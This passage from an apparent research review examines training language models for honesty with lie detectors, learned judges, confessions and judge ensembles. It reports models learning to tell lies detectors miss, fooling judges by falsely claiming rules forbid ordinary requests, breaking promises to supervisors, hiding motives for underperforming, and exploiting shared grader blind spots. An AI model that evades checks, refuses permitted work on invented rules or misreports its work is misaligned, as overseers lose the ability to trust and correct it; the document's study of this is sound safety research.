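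Preference labels also weaken the effect of a heavy penalty, because a labeler who already picks flagged lies only 12% of the time can't pick them much less often. If the reward model can't distinguish missed lies from flagged ones, it will score the truth higher if the labeler chooses the lie in fewer than half of all pairs. That requires a detection rate of at least 38% when P is 1. Raising P to 8 lowers the required rate only to 32%, not to 10%. Standard GRPO has a similar effect because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. In a group of seven truthful answers and one flagged lie, the lie gets the same normalized score of −2.6 whether P is 1 or 8.

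### Why high detection rates produced honesty

Even a detector that catches 95% of lies misses some, and those lies would earn a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best possible policy under their rewards would still lie wherever the detector would miss it. The policies trained with good detectors were honest because they failed to find this strategy.

One reason is that a detector that catches more lies leaves fewer missed ones for the reward model to learn from. The 90% of DolusChat used for preference learning contains 58,500 lies. A detector that catches 70% of them misses 17,550, while one that catches 99% misses only 585. That is too few for the reward model to learn what the missed lies have in common, so it can't guide the policy toward similar lies.

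A second experiment supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave replaced the usual reward model with one that learned directly from the values 2, 1 and −1 instead of from the labeler's noisy choices. This model stands in for a more capable reward model trained on ordinary labels. Policies trained with it became honest only above a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the usual reward model. Honesty was harder to achieve because the new model had learned the labeler's preferences more accurately, including the preference for undetected lies.

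The shortage of examples may not be the whole explanation. The better reward model recognized about 55% of missed lies when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Between those two detection rates, the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the moderate loss of recognition alone could cause such a large change in behavior.

### Staying close to an honest model

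The KL penalty also affected honesty. At a detection rate of about 70%, GRPO policies with a penalty weight below 0.05 answered about 90% of prompts with undetected lies. Deception fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave raised the weight. At the lowest weights, the lies became repetitive and formulaic. At a detection rate of about 90%, the weight mattered much less, and for DPO it made no significant difference.

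The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains this protection. If a missed lie earns one point more than the truth, that policy multiplies the odds of such a lie by e^(1/weight). The table shows how often the best policy tells these lies for two reference models, one that tells them 5% of the time and one that tells them 50% of the time.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Reference model lies 5% of the time | Reference model lies 50% of the time |
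|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 88% |
| 1 | 13% | 73% |

A strong KL penalty preserves whatever honesty the reference model has, so it works well only if that model is honest. The first row also suggests why the penalty can't account for the honest policies in the main experiment. Those runs used a weight of 0.1, and at that weight a policy that had fully learned the advantage of lies the detector misses would have told almost only those lies.

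The reference model can itself become less honest, because it learns to imitate the chosen answers and some of those are lies. Cundy and Gleave saw little effect from this step, but a follow-up by an overlapping group, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), found a larger one. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, a detection rate of 70% and the original standard of judgment, the starting model deceived in 23.5% of its answers, the reference model in 39% and the final policy in 57.5%, so nearly half of the increase came before reinforcement learning began. A developer could avoid this early increase by imitating only answers that experts had checked, or by measuring the KL divergence from the starting model instead.

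### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend in deception as size increased. In theory, larger models could be either more or less deceptive. Detectors work better on larger models because lies and truths are easier to separate in the activations. But larger reward models can learn from fewer examples, which may help them find lies that the detector misses.

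Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a method similar to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy ended at about the same distance from its reference model. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable only at detection rates of 80% or more, and they could do only a few runs with the largest model.

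This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate resistance to the incentive, because the smallest models were deceptive about 80% of the time before training and the largest less than 20%. Small models often invent facts that aren't in the prompt, which the judge counts as deception even though it may only be inaccuracy. At detection rates of 80% or less, the larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies over truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the larger models' more honest starting point made up for this. Their statistical analysis supports the idea, but it is correlational.

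They also tested a stricter judge, which counts an answer as deceptive if it is meant to make the reader believe something the context doesn't support, including by omission. For the policy in the example above, the measured deception rate was 74% under the stricter judge, compared with 57.5% under the original. A person who labeled the 33 answers on which the judges disagreed, without seeing either verdict, sided with the stricter judge on 28. The policy had learned to leave out bad news, play it down or change the subject. The original judge tended to pass such answers as truthful, so the original results may understate how deceptive the evasive policies were.

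### The detection rate in practice

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on the kind of data that training will use. Their detector achieved this on DolusChat, catching about 91% of lies at a false alarm rate of about 1%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. Developers who want to save on expert labels have a reason to lower the false alarm rate, and the resulting loss in detection could push GRPO past the turning point.

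The rate is harder to reach when the detector's training data differ from the answers it screens. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other datasets and set each one's threshold to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. The table gives the share of truthful answers that the detectors flagged as lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
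| Simple true and false statements | 14% | Not reported |

Policies trained with the transferred detectors were about as honest as the others, but sending half of all truthful answers to experts would defeat the purpose of the method. A detector trained on other models' answers also did badly on the model's own answers. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high detection rates. Setting the threshold also required true labels for DolusChat itself, without which a developer wouldn't know the detection rate.

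Lies that models told without being instructed to were even harder to detect. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write their own answers, most of the deceptive ones came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and the detector separated these from truthful answers almost perfectly. But it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. At these rates, even a penalty of 8 would not cancel the reward gained from the average lie.

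These lies were mostly subtle, and some revealed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so part of the failure may be due to the labels. But an honesty constraint has to deal with the lies that a model tells unprompted, and a detection rate of 99% on instructed lies gives little assurance about those. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also had difficulty with detectors they trained on lies that open models had told in their own words. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, these detectors barely did better than a language model simply instructed to look for lies.

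### Whether to train this way

Part of the case for such training is that it makes better use of limited expert checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and a developer has enough experts for 18,000 checks. Checking answers at random would cover 15% of them, and a lie would receive an average reward of 1.55, more than the truth does. Cundy and Gleave calculate that the same number of checks could be enough to train a detector on 300 lies and have experts review everything it flags. That detector would catch about 80% of the lies, which would lower the average reward for a lie to −0.4. The policy would then get more reward for telling the truth than for lying, provided it doesn't learn to evade the detector.

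A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, rejects flagged answers without consulting an expert. It is closer to a strict honesty constraint than the full method is, because it rejects a flagged answer even if the answer is truthful and otherwise good. Cundy and Gleave found that the two methods gave similar results at most detection rates, but one policy trained with SOLiD-Defer became much more deceptive at a 95% detection rate. They suspected that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this effect, even when the detector flagged about half of all truthful answers.

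Cundy and Gleave also expect developers to use such methods whether or not researchers approve. Even showing labelers a warning when an answer looks deceptive would have the same structure, so it is better to know which settings are dangerous. Besides a high detection rate, they recommend training methods that don't explore, such as DPO, a strong KL penalty toward a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor not used in training.

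The main objection to training with a lie detector is that it can make the detector's scores unreliable as evidence, because a low score may then only mean that the policy has learned to tell lies the detector misses. The last recommendation answers this objection. Cundy and Gleave limit the risk by using the detector only for labeling, so the policy never receives its score directly, but their policies still learned to evade it through the reward model. A separate monitor can reveal this evasion if it misses different lies, but developers would have to avoid using it to choose between training runs, since that would also select for lies it misses.

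Developers have reasons to abandon the other recommended settings, even though these kept the policies honest in the experiments. Reinforcement learning usually produces more capable models than DPO does, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties.

Their evidence comes from one dataset, simulated labelers and models that had already learned to be fairly honest. They expect the same three factors (detection rate, exploration and the KL penalty) to matter elsewhere, but they expect the turning point of 70% to 75% to change. Real labelers would presumably prefer lies on only some prompts, which could weaken the incentive to lie overall while leaving it strong where users most want reassurance. DolusChat has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiment can't show how much helpfulness a policy would lose by staying honest, or whether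 a real demand for helpfulness would push it toward lies the detector misses as strongly as the simulated labeler did.

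## Stronger graders and separate honesty rewards

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was a simple classifier, and the lies it missed earned more reward than the truth. Developers could try using a grader that reasons about an answer before scoring it, which might miss fewer lies. They could also try a reward that depends only on honesty, which would give the policy less incentive to find lies the grader still misses.

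### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared language model judges that score an answer immediately with judges that first reason in writing. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model stood in for the truth. This gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9 for overall quality, including accuracy. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its grades to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary judges learned only the grades, while most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The judges then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

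Nearly every policy ended up with almost perfect grades from its own judge, but the gold judge's grades often differed. The table reports agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Judge used in training | Parameters | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' final grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 billion | 87.8 | Low |
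| Ordinary, given the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 14 billion | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, without imitation | 8 billion | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, with imitation | 4 billion | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, with imitation | 8 billion | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted these outcomes. The two reasoning judges that scored about 86 trained very different policies, and the ordinary judge with criteria scored higher than both but failed. Using a larger ordinary judge only delayed the collapse, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it. Judges that had learned to reason for about 980 tokens trained better policies than those that reasoned for about 40.

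Reasoning judges do not seem to solve overoptimization, although the grades alone would suggest that they do. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the successful policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy consistently declined ordinary requests, falsely claimed that a rule forbade them, and added text that vouched for its own answer. The gold judge gave such answers high grades, even after Liu and colleagues added warnings about this pattern to its instructions.

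The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this small policy's creative writing above a baseline model's about 90% of the time, so the policy ranked ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The policies built on two other models scored lower on this benchmark.

The most likely explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also inherits its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool both. This would also explain why immediate judges did better in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, where the gold model also answered immediately. In both experiments, the judges that worked most like the gold model did best when the gold model did the scoring. A gold-score experiment can therefore make a grader look safer than it is, because the policy may have fooled the gold model as well.

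Liu and colleagues measured general quality, not honesty, but the policy's answers were plainly dishonest in content. Each contained an invented rule, and a judge instructed to value accuracy still approved. An honesty grader would catch this falsehood if it could look up the real rules, but if it saw only the answer, it would have to determine from that alone whether the rule was real.

### Training for truthfulness among other traits

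Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI obtained more encouraging results in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They had a language model write conversations that each test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness. The conversations cover 12 domains, from medicine to law, and each has its own grading criteria. In one conversation, the user can't find a clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer retracts the claim, invents no new citation and explains what the remaining evidence supports.

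These conversations made up 5% of the data for one model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.54 for truthfulness and the baseline scored 0.37. More importantly, the first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the project's dataset, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

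Two control experiments make this result more convincing. In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did under the trait reward, so the grading must have caused the gains. In the second, the added conversations covered only health, but the model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and cheating in code.

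The trained model was also harder to corrupt with a prompt. When both models were told to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12.

This is the best evidence so far that optimizing a learned grade for honesty can improve honesty beyond what the grader evaluates. A policy that had learned only to satisfy the criteria for invented conversations about turmeric would probably not have cheated less in code. But the conclusion depends on whether the other evaluations can detect dishonesty that the training grader would miss.

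### Which evaluations share the grader's blind spots

The training criteria reward signs of honesty that are visible in the text, such as a retraction, an admission of uncertainty or the absence of invented sources. Another grader that reads the same text with similar criteria will probably miss the same lies. This applies most to the held-out conversations, which came from the same process as the training data. It applies less to the health evaluations that use physician-written criteria, because physicians know facts that the policy might get wrong. But these evaluations would still miss a misleading statement that no criterion covers.

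MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, is more independent because it compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements in neutral conditions. The trained model did better on it. Coding tasks with no legitimate solution should be more independent still, because a program that seems to succeed must have cheated, whatever the model writes about it. On one such test, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.15 to 0.36 among the tasks that neither model refused. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues used impossible coding tasks to study monitoring, the two models misbehaved almost equally often (49.7% and 47.3%). These results are hard to reconcile, which matters because impossible tasks are the strongest outside check.

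Refusals complicate the tests of deception because the trained model refused more often than the baseline (23.9% versus 13.2% across the alignment evaluations). The last column below therefore compares scores only on prompts that both models answered. "Chain of thought" means the model's written reasoning.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained model | Change in score where neither refused |
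|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought deception | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3% | 15.9% | +0.011 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |

On three of these four evaluations, the gain nearly disappears. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they left out refusals, but seven of those 20 measure the traits it was trained on. The average gain was 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13.

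A refusal contains no lie, so it satisfies an honesty constraint but makes the model less helpful. Excluding refusals may understate the trained model's improvement, if it refused the prompts on which it would otherwise have deceived someone. The figures are therefore compatible with a real fall in deception, but they are weak evidence that the model deceives less when it does answer such prompts. In everyday conversations, the trained model refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline.

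Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that different alignment evaluations partly measure the same tendencies. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 evaluations had an average correlation of 0.11, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. Either shared tendencies in the models or shared patterns in how the graders score would explain this.

The experiment also applied limited optimization pressure, since only 5% of the data rewarded the traits. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the gold score also improved early in optimization and declined later. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not extend the training to look for a peak, so their results can't show how much further a developer could safely train.

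### Policies that track what the grader rewards

A model may behave honestly in training because it has learned to be honest, or because it expects honesty to score well. These two motives produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on such beliefs.

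The method has three steps.

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what a grader rewards and what another party wants. The other party may be users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law, and it always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards.
2. One copy of the tested model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
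3. Both copies do the same task. The more their behavior follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

Højmark and colleagues used documents to tell the model about the grader because a capable model might treat such a claim in its prompt as a test. They made the grader's and users' preferences conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

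They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needs that tool to complete a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completed tasks and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

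| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completed tasks | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completed tasks roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

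A third set of tests used coding style questions unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence on the model's choices still grew over the run, though more on some tasks than others. When the documents described conflicts among users, leadership and the law, the model's choices changed much less. Later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing the documents.

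Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. They also applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another organization had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The grader's influence on one of this model's style choices was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

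The honesty results come from two checkpoints of a single run, and the documents described situations much like the tests. The model is also old, and the safety training it lacked might have reduced the effect. However, the late checkpoint's behavior is more worrying because it broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completed tasks. It was apparently already acting as if completion was what counted.

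This finding is partly good news for an honesty constraint. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who graded honesty reliably might have gotten honest behavior. But this kind of honesty covers only what the model thinks the grader can check. In the experiments described so far, policies had to discover a grader's misses by trial and error. A policy that reasons about its grader could anticipate them, for example by inferring from the grader's lack of access to the logs that a false claim to have run a test would go undetected.

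Such a policy would also do well on any honesty evaluation it recognizes as a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this worry for their model with 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognize as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points instead of 9.1. Some of the difference could come from behavior that appears only under testing, or the 16 evaluations may leave less room for improvement.

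### A separate reward for honest reports

The other approach keeps the same grader but changes the reward a lie can receive. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to write *confessions*. After its main answer, the model writes a report that lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer achieved it, and notes any doubts or judgment calls. The report's reward depends only on its honesty, and the report doesn't affect the answer's reward. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 this way, adding confessions to 25% of its training.

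Rewarding honesty separately keeps the task reward from influencing the honesty score. A confession doesn't have to be helpful, so a lie that the judge misses earns no more than an honest confession that the judge accepts.

The judge's errors still matter, but in a different way. If the judge accepts an honest report with probability p and a false one with probability q, honesty earns more on average whenever p is greater than q, even if q is high. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of success and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick is the better strategy for the answer. In the confession, a false claim to have solved the problem might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and show how it worked, which a judge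 can easily confirm. The greater danger is therefore a judge that often rejects true admissions, since this would teach the policy to deny everything.

Barak and colleagues support this argument with an experiment that used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a specified number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. Yet the same judge also graded the confessions, and the accuracy of confessions about those answers rose to nearly 100%. A judge that can't find an error unaided can often verify it once someone has pointed it out.

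Barak and colleagues also used tests of other kinds of misbehavior to compare confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because its reports were already mostly correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and why, whereas the original model often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of whether models deliberately underperform to avoid a restriction. There, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not its motive for doing so. This is a serious omission because the motive is what makes such answers deceptive.

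Models were more likely to leave a failure out of their confessions when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. This pattern suits a measure of honesty, though it would be a weakness in a measure of accuracy, because a confused model may sincerely believe it did well.

### What confessions leave unprotected

A confession reports on an answer already given, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent misbehavior. In the word-count experiment, the user still receives a letter with false numbers. The policy also keeps the reward for those numbers, so training continues to encourage them. This might produce a model that deceives its users and admits it in a report they never see.

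Withdrawing the reward for any answer that the model admits was dishonest would use confessions to enforce an honesty constraint, but it would also restore the incentive to hide dishonesty that the separation removed. Suppose a deceptive answer has earned one point, an accepted report earns another, and the judge accepts 90% of honest reports and 50% of false ones. The table gives the average total for both kinds of report.

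| Rule | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| The answer keeps its point whatever happens | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The answer loses its point if the model admits the deception or the judge discovers it | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Under the second rule, lying in the report brings a higher reward, even though the judge is as good as before. Developers can still use confessions to monitor a model, find weaknesses in a task's grader or withhold a bad answer from a user, as long as these decisions don't affect the policy's reward. This requires some restraint, because the confessions reveal the answers that developers would most like to penalize.

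Barak and colleagues note that, in this format, a model may answer truthfully about the objectives it was asked to consider and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. The model also writes its own list of objectives, so if it doesn't count flattery as a failing, it may praise a weak essay and then report full compliance.

### Weighing the optimistic and pessimistic readings

On the optimistic reading, honesty is easier to train than the worst cases imply. A small amount of training on truthfulness and related traits improved behavior in unrelated domains, and even a weak judge could verify an honest admission. The exploits that Liu and colleagues found came from optimizing a single general-quality score over a long run, and developers can avoid training that way.

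A pessimist would say that these successes come from the easy part of the problem. The gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues report mostly disappear on deception tests when neither model refuses. Confessions work because they remove the conflict between honesty and helpfulness, but that conflict remains in the main answer. The o3 checkpoints suggest that long training for capabilities pushes a model toward satisfying its grader, and developers have strong commercial reasons to continue it.

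The readings concern different amounts of optimization, so they conflict less than they seem to. Grading honesty looks worthwhile when optimization is moderate and the dishonesty is visible in the text, which is also where the optimistic evidence is better. A strict constraint has to hold under heavy optimization on the prompts where lying increases reward most, and none of the positive results tested that. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a better grader could leave fewer dishonest answers but make them harder to find, because they would also fool the stronger judges that developers use as a check. A panel of judges would help only if the judges had different weaknesses.

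A longer version of the trait experiment could show which reading is more accurate. Researchers would increase the share of honesty training until the grader's scores stopped rising, then compare the model's statements with its separately elicited beliefs, counting only the prompts it answers. If honesty by that measure rose along with the grader's scores, the result would support the optimistic reading where it now has the least support.

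## Ensembles of cost models

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same answer, and a rule that combines their scores. If five cost models make different mistakes, the others will probably catch a lie that one of them misses. Suppose each model misses 5% of lies. If their misses are independent, all five miss about three lies in ten million. If they all miss the same 5%, the ensemble catches no more lies than one model would. Real ensembles fall in between, depending on how many of their misses the models share.

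### Combining the scores

There are three common rules for turning several costs into one:

- The mean rule takes the average cost.
- The worst-case rule takes the highest cost.
- The disagreement rule takes the mean and adds a penalty, which is a constant k times the variance of the costs.

For reward models, the cautious estimate is the lowest reward, or the mean minus the penalty. Developers who reuse reward-model code for costs have to change it to take the highest cost, or the mean plus the penalty. If they kept the minimum, an answer would pass if a single member wrongly gave it a low cost.

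The table applies the rules to four invented answers, with a threshold of 0 and k = 0.5.

| Answer | Costs from five models | Mean | Worst case | Mean plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −2, −1, −2, −1, −2 | −1.6 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Honest, but one model flags it | −2, −2, −2, −2, 1 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Lie that fools one model | −9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| Lie that fools all five | −1, −2, −1, −2, −2 | −1.6 | −1 | −1.5 |

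The mean passes the third answer because one extreme error outweighs four correct scores. Both cautious rules reject it. The worst-case rule also rejects the honest answer in the second row, and such false alarms accumulate across models. If each of the five models independently flags 5% of honest answers, 23% of honest answers are flagged by at least one. No rule catches the lie in the last row, because its costs look just like those of the honest answer in the first.

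### Early experiments with reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-score experiment with ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. Five much smaller reward models were trained on its preferences and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

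When best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 drafts, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when labels were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. A small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

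The members' scores also showed how the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only by about 20% when the policy was penalized for disagreement between them. The policy had apparently been moving toward answers that some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this. But the labels were flipped at random, so the members had no common bias to learn.

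In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

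All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 drafts more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining selected better summaries of Reddit posts than other ensembles or single models did. A larger reward model preferred their selections to the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining were also the least likely to show overoptimization.

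The ensemble members shared errors that the policy could exploit. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. A model trained to write better summaries doubled their length and copied more from the source. Every member gave these changes higher scores, so combining the scores did not help.

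The task closest to honesty rewarded summaries that were consistent with their source. All ensemble members favored short summaries with fewer numbers, and ensembles brought little improvement. A summary that makes few claims contains few errors, so an honesty constraint could similarly push a policy toward vague answers that all of its cost models favor.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. (Penalizing unfamiliar answers directly, which doesn't require an ensemble, is another way to address this.)

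### The effective number of judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. Their theory concerns judges of quality, but it works the same way for costs. The cost from judge j is

C_j(y) = H(y) + b_j + e_j(y)

This is the earlier formula with a separate error e_j for each judge and one new term, b_j, which is a constant offset for the prompt. Suppose the errors of J judges each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by J² gives

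variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/J. The correlated judges are therefore worth only

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges (5/3.4). As the number of judges J grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the error correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1.67.

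| Judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.67 |

Lowering the correlation between judges helps more than adding judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.2 work better than any number with a correlation of 0.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine language models from seven model families were. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the most common of 100 human labels. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 judges with independent errors. Adding more similar judges would not raise that number above about 2.6.

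The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the vote was right on about 94%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Having the judges reason before they voted lowered the effective number to 1.94. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, also finds highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even when their architectures and providers differ. As cost models improve, they may therefore share more of their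 remaining errors.

The effective number describes the error of an average, but the worst-case rule fails only when every member misses the same lie. Afrin and Shihab note that pairwise correlations between judges can't determine how often this happens, so developers have to measure it directly. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. At least one judge was wrong on 71%. If judgments of honesty followed the same pattern, a worst-case rule with nine judges would miss about one lie in twenty and reject most honest answers.

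### Disagreement as a warning signal

Disagreement between judges looks like a natural measure of how far to trust them. To see what it measures, split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u of the judge's own. If these parts are independent and the judges have the same offset, then

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

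The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. Compare two panels of five judges, each with a total error variance of 1:

| Panel | Shared variance | Each judge's own variance | Variance of the mean error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Similar judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A developer who relied on agreement would choose the second panel, even though the variance of its mean error is more than four times as large.

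Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the judges' shared error. Let h(y) be any function that averages zero over the candidate answers. Adding h(y) to the true dishonesty H(y) and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, along with any statistic computed from the scores. Suppose all judges score a piece of flattering feedback at −2. Its true dishonesty may be −2, with no error, or +3, with every judge wrong by −5. Only outside evidence or further assumptions can separate these cases.

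*From Many Voices to One* (2025) takes the second route with CARE, a method that treats true quality and confounders such as answer length as separate hidden factors behind the judges' scores. CARE can correct a shared preference for long answers if the assumed structure is right. To apply it to honesty, developers would have to justify assumptions that separate honesty from the judges' shared preference for confident answers.

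High disagreement is still a useful warning. In Kohli's data, the panel was right on 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed and on 90.9% of those where all nine agreed. A rise in disagreement during training, like the one Coste and colleagues saw, is a reason to pause and collect new labels. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the unanimous panel was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

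Penalizing disagreement between cost models during training probably makes that disagreement less useful as a warning. The policy would learn to avoid lies that the cost models score differently, but training would not discourage lies that all of them miss.

### Selecting from many answers

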